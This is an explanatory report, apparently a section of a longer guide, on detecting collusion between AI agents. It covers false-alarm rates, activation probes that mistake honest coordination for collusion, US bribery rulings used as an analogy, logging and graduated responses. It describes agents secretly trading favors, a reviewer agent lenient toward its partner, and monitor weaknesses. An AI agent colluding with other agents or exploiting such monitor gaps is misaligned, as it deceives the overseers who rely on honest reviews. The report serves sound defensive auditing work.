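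The auditor also has to guess how common arrangements are. If only 0.1 percent of pairs had one, a flag would be correct 1.6 percent of the time after one test and 20 percent after two. The number of flags is little help in estimating how common they are. We expect 141 flags if 1 percent of pairs have an arrangement and about 122 if none do, but chance alone moves the total by about 11 in either direction. If the true false-alarm rate were 6 percent, we would expect 147 flags even if no pairs had an arrangement.

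### Monitors that mistake cooperation for collusion

A false-alarm rate depends on which innocent agents the auditor used to measure it. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, show that an easy choice of innocent agents can be misleading. They studied monitors that look for collusion in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing. In their simulations, three to eight agents discuss a decision for four rounds and then vote. Some agents receive a secret instruction to push the option that the evidence doesn't support.

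Earlier researchers had tested such monitors on colluders, who had this instruction, and honest agents, who didn't. A monitor could therefore score well just by recognizing the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused it, and agents that coordinated in private for an honest purpose. They then rebuilt a published detector that looks for agents whose activations differ from normal:

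| Agents | Share the detector flagged |
|---|---|
| Colluders | 88% |
| Agents that refused to collude | 85% |
| Agents that coordinated honestly | 76% |
| Ordinary agents | 19% |

A probe (a small classifier trained on activations) did better when its training included these innocent look-alikes, catching 86 percent of collusion attempts with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. But it was still mostly detecting the instruction. When the model's input included the instruction, the probe always ranked colluders above refusers. Without the instruction, it ranked a random colluder above a random refuser only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

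Mohsin and Rahman also trained a probe on agents that all had the same instruction and chose for themselves whether to join in. This probe came closer to detecting the decision itself but caught only 45 percent of attempts at the same false-alarm rate. Honest coordinators set off its worst false alarms, apparently because it responded to any private agreement.

The percentages come from small open-weight models in scenarios written by one person, and most of the colluders were following instructions. These figures may not carry over to agents that start trading favors on their own. The flaw in the earlier tests applies more widely, because any monitor can look accurate if the innocent examples are nothing like the guilty ones.

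Suppose that a tenth of the 2,450 pairs cooperate honestly and that the auditor's test flags 76 percent of them, as the detector did, but only 5 percent of the other innocent pairs. One flag in 16 is then correct. Adding a second test with the same weakness raises this only to about one in ten, because most of the honest cooperators are flagged by both tests.

An auditor should therefore try each test on pairs whose behavior is known, including innocent pairs that resemble a bargain:

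| Pair in the test set | How to create it | Test it is likely to fool |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | Instruct both agents to help when they can and expect nothing back | Counts of favors |
| Gratitude | Let one agent receive help, with no terms, before it judges the other's requests | Timing tests, and replays that delete the help |
| Shared preference | Use two copies of one model that have never dealt with each other | Comparisons of approval rates |
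| Fair turn-taking | Have a scheduler send each job to whichever agent has done less | Tests for an even favor balance |
| Refused bargain | Have A offer credits for an approval and B decline | Searches of messages |

The guilty pairs need variety too, including long delays, payments in installments, and bargains in which one side defaulted. Mohsin and Rahman found that a rule that checked only for votes for the colluders' option looked almost perfect after the vote and detected nothing before it. Similarly, if an auditor counts a pair as guilty only when both sides delivered, a simple count of returned favors would look like an excellent test even though it would miss every bargain not yet repaid.

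The auditor should report the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of innocent pair, which requires many examples of each kind. If a test flags none of 20 turn-taking pairs, its true false-alarm rate for such pairs could still be as high as 14 percent. Measuring a rate of 5 percent to within two percentage points takes about 475 pairs.

A threshold set for one task may also be wrong for another. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their probe between committee votes and code reviews, a threshold chosen to give 1 percent false alarms gave 2.5 percent in one direction and 4.0 percent in the other. They suggest resetting the threshold on honest records from the new task. This requires no examples of collusion, but the auditor has to be confident that the records are honest.

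### What US courts have required as proof of an exchange

Even if every test shows that A's loans influence B, the auditor still has to distinguish a bargain from gratitude. US courts face a similar problem when a public official has received money and done something for the person who paid. Their rulings concern people's criminal liability, not AI agents, but they show what evidence has counted as proof that one act was a condition of the other.

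Courts require the strictest proof for campaign contributions, because legislators routinely help people who have donated to them. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), a lower court had upheld the extortion conviction of a West Virginia legislator who took money from doctors, without requiring proof of a quid pro quo. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that campaign contribution cases require such proof. It described a quid pro quo as a payment in return for an explicit promise or undertaking by the official to act or not to act.

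A year later, in *Evans v. United States* (1992), the Court said that prosecutors need only show that an official obtained a payment he was not entitled to, knowing that it was in return for official acts. In a separate opinion quoted in The New Republic's *Will the Supreme Court Make Bribery Even Easier?*, Justice Kennedy said that the two sides need not state the exchange expressly, because otherwise "knowing winks and nods" could defeat the law. Appeals courts disagreed about how to reconcile the two rulings. According to *Explicit, Express, and Everything in Between* (2011), three of them had applied *McCormick* to campaign contributions and *Evans* to all other payments.

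Neither ruling settles what to do when benefits continue for years and no payment matches a particular decision. Prosecutors have used a "stream of benefits" theory in such cases, including that of Michael Madigan, the former speaker of the Illinois House. According to NPR Illinois' *Former Illinois House Speaker Michael Madigan asks U.S. Supreme Court to hear* (2026), the electricity company ComEd paid five of his allies $1.3 million over eight years so that he would look more favorably on its legislation. The money went through other firms, and the allies did hardly any work for ComEd.

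The judge told the jury that the thing of value could be a stream of benefits exchanged for one or more official actions. Madigan argued on appeal that a conviction required an agreement to act on a specific question or matter. CBS News' *Former Illinois House Speaker Mike Madigan's attorneys to make case in appeal* reports that his lawyers also said ComEd had merely tried to curry favor, as constituents do every day. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction in April 2026. The International Union of Operating Engineers Local 150 (2026) objects in a brief that people can't know what is illegal if prosecutors don't have to identify a particular agreement made before the official acts. Madigan asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and Miller (2026) reports in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup* that the justices were due to consider his request on December 4, 2026.

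An official may receive the money only after the decision. In 2013, the city of Portage, Indiana, bought five trash trucks for about $1.1 million, and in 2014 the seller paid the mayor, James Snyder, $13,000, which he said was for consulting. In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the federal bribery law for state and local officials doesn't cover gifts given as thanks for past acts. A reward is still a bribe under that law if the two sides agreed on it before the decision, however late the payment comes.

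| Situation | What prosecutors had to prove about the exchange |
|---|---|
| Campaign contribution (*McCormick*) | The official explicitly promised or undertook to act in return |
| Other payment (*Evans*) | The official knew that the payment was in return for official acts |
| Benefits over many years (Madigan's trial) | The benefits were part of an exchange for one or more official actions |
| Payment after the decision (*Snyder*) | The two sides agreed on the reward before the decision |

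Later cases have applied these distinctions without settling all of them. The Seventh Circuit upheld another conviction in *United States v. Cui*. According to *The White Collar Appeal*, a summary by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that the jury instructions had conveyed the need for a quid pro quo well enough, but invited a committee to reconsider the standard wording. In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld a retired Navy admiral's convictions. Lyskawa (2026), in *DC Circ. Affirms Navy Admiral's Convictions, Cites Atty Error*, reports evidence that he helped a company win a contract in exchange for a job after he retired, so here too the reward came after the favor.

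The Supreme Court has left open how clear the evidence must be when the only payments are lawful campaign contributions. Montgomery (2026) recounts in *Supreme Court Overturns P.G. Sittenfeld ’07’s Bribery Conviction* that Sittenfeld, a Cincinnati councilman, accepted $20,000 in contributions from undercover agents. He asked the Court whether a jury may convict on ambiguous evidence that an official made an act conditional on a contribution. In April 2026, after President Trump had pardoned him, the Court cleared the way for lower courts to dismiss the case and did not answer the question. Another petition, listed in SCOTUSblog's *Borges v. United States*, raises the same question.

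The *Snyder* majority also said that the wording of the law prevents an official who takes a bribe from defending himself by claiming that he would have made the same decision anyway. Prosecutors therefore had to prove an agreement, but not that the money changed the outcome. A replay that deletes a loan measures only whether the loan changed the outcome, so it would show no effect if B had promised A an approval that it would have given anyway.

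Lawmakers can avoid having to prove an agreement by restricting the gift itself. Federal officials face up to two years in prison for accepting a prohibited gift and up to fifteen for a bribe, though ethics rules allow gifts worth $20 or less. A company could similarly ban agents from lending credits to any agent that reviews their requests. An auditor could then prove a violation from the ledger alone. The ban would also prevent some useful loans, and agents could still trade favors it doesn't cover.

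### The records an auditor needs

To show that A and B agreed on an exchange before B's decision, the auditor needs records from before the decision, possibly from months earlier. Idowu and colleagues recommend building the logging described in section one into a system from the start. For deferred favors, the most useful records are these:

| Record | What it helps the auditor establish |
|---|---|
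| Times from one shared clock | Whether a message or transfer came before the decision |
| Transfers of every kind, including data and work | Whether A paid in a form that the credit ledger doesn't show |
| Every decision, including refusals, with the reason B gave at the time | Whether B treated A differently from other agents |
| Everything an agent read from or wrote to memory | Whether B had a record of the loan when it decided |
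| A lasting identity for each agent, with its model version | Whether a favor balance continued after an agent changed its name |

B's written reason may be false, but the auditor can check it. If B writes that it approved a request because the tests had passed, the auditor can look up the test results. The log also needs to show what each agent could have done, such as whether A had idle credits when it turned down B's request for a loan.

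Text is cheap to store. If each of the 50 agents takes 200 loggable actions a day and a short entry takes 500 bytes, a year of entries fills less than 2 gigabytes. Saving 20 kilobytes of messages and reasons with each action takes about 73 gigabytes a year. Saving the whole history an agent had read, at perhaps 400 kilobytes each time, takes about 1.5 terabytes a year, but the company can reduce this by storing only what changed since the last save.

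Activations take up much more space than text. Mohsin and Rahman's came to about 120 gigabytes for several thousand short discussions. They released a script that regenerates the activations from the saved text, and a company could also regenerate its own this way as long as it still has access to the model version that wrote the text. Going through the logs may cost more than storing them. Idowu and colleagues warn that large systems can produce more data than traditional audits can handle.

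The company also has to protect privacy, because agents' messages may contain customers' data or private information about employees. It could keep the short entries for several years and the full text for a limited time, which has to be longer than the longest delay the auditor wants to investigate. It could let the auditor open the full text only for pairs of agents that a test has flagged.

Replacing names with codes protects people too, but each agent must keep the same code for as long as a debt could last. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents changing pseudonyms to keep them from forming stable partnerships. Both are possible if the agents see only the changing pseudonyms and the auditor has a protected list that links them. Deciding when an updated agent counts as a new one is harder. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could change a penalized model slightly and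 redeploy it under a new name to clear its record. Recording the model version and what happened to the agent's memory lets the auditor judge whether the old relationship could have survived the update.

### Matching the response to the evidence

Idowu and colleagues propose closer scrutiny when confidence is low, restrictions on communication when it is moderate, and sanctions only when it is high. How confident a company needs to be depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Let G be what a response saves if the pair has an arrangement, and C what it costs if the pair is honest. The response is better than doing nothing if the probability of an arrangement is above

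C/(C + G)

Here are three possible responses to suspicions about A and B, with invented monthly values in credits:

| Response | G, saved if there is an arrangement | C, lost if the pair is honest | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another reviewer rechecks B's borderline approvals of A | 600 | 50 | 8% |
| A random draw sends half of A's borderline requests to other reviewers | 500 | 150 | 23% |
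| B no longer handles A's requests | 1,000 | 400 | 29% |

With these values, one flag raises the probability of an arrangement to 14 percent, which justifies only closer review. Two independent flags raise it to 72 percent, which justifies any of the three actions, and separation saves the most on average. Separation becomes better than closer review at about 47 percent. But if only 0.1 percent of pairs have an arrangement, one flag justifies no action and two justify only closer review.

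This calculation leaves out the value of new evidence. Closer review shows how many of B's approvals an independent reviewer would have refused, though not why B was lenient. To keep the second reviewer unbiased, the auditor can mix A's requests with other agents' and hide which pair is under suspicion. The review may delay an honest pair but does them little other harm.

**Random reassignment** of A's requests lets the auditor compare reviewers as described in section five, but an honest pair loses some of the benefit of a reviewer that knows A's work. If B approves 60 percent of A's borderline requests and other reviewers approve 40 percent, the auditor needs about 95 requests reviewed by B and 95 reviewed by others to detect the difference. For a single pair with ten borderline requests a month, that takes about 19 months.

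The auditor can get an answer sooner by combining data from the flagged pairs, preferably after a second test. After one test, only one in seven of the 141 flagged pairs has an arrangement, so the average difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to less than three. Detecting a difference that small takes about 9,800 requests, or seven months of work from all the flagged pairs. After two tests, about 22 pairs remain and the average difference is 14 points, so the auditor needs only about 370 requests, which those pairs produce in less than two months. The result applies to the group, so the auditor still can't tell which pairs have an arrangement.

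**Separation** stops B from favoring A directly, but it hurts an honest pair the most and leaves no new decisions to study. The company can still learn something by letting A continue lending to B. If A stops lending once B can no longer approve its requests, the loans look more like payments. If A continues, it may be generous or repaying an old debt. Separation also doesn't correct a habit of leniency like the one in *Sticky Collusion*.

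Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team responsible for the agents' performance not control the thresholds for detecting collusion or imposing penalties. That team might be reluctant to break up a productive pair.

Idowu and colleagues also recommend random audits, so that agents can't predict when someone will check them. These audits may deter bargains, but they will find few of those that the first test missed. In the example, about five of the 2,309 unflagged pairs are guilty, so a random sample of 100 would probably contain none of them.

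The company should save both agents' notes, histories and model versions before it takes any of these steps. Deleting B's memory might end an arrangement, but it would also destroy the evidence of whether there was one.
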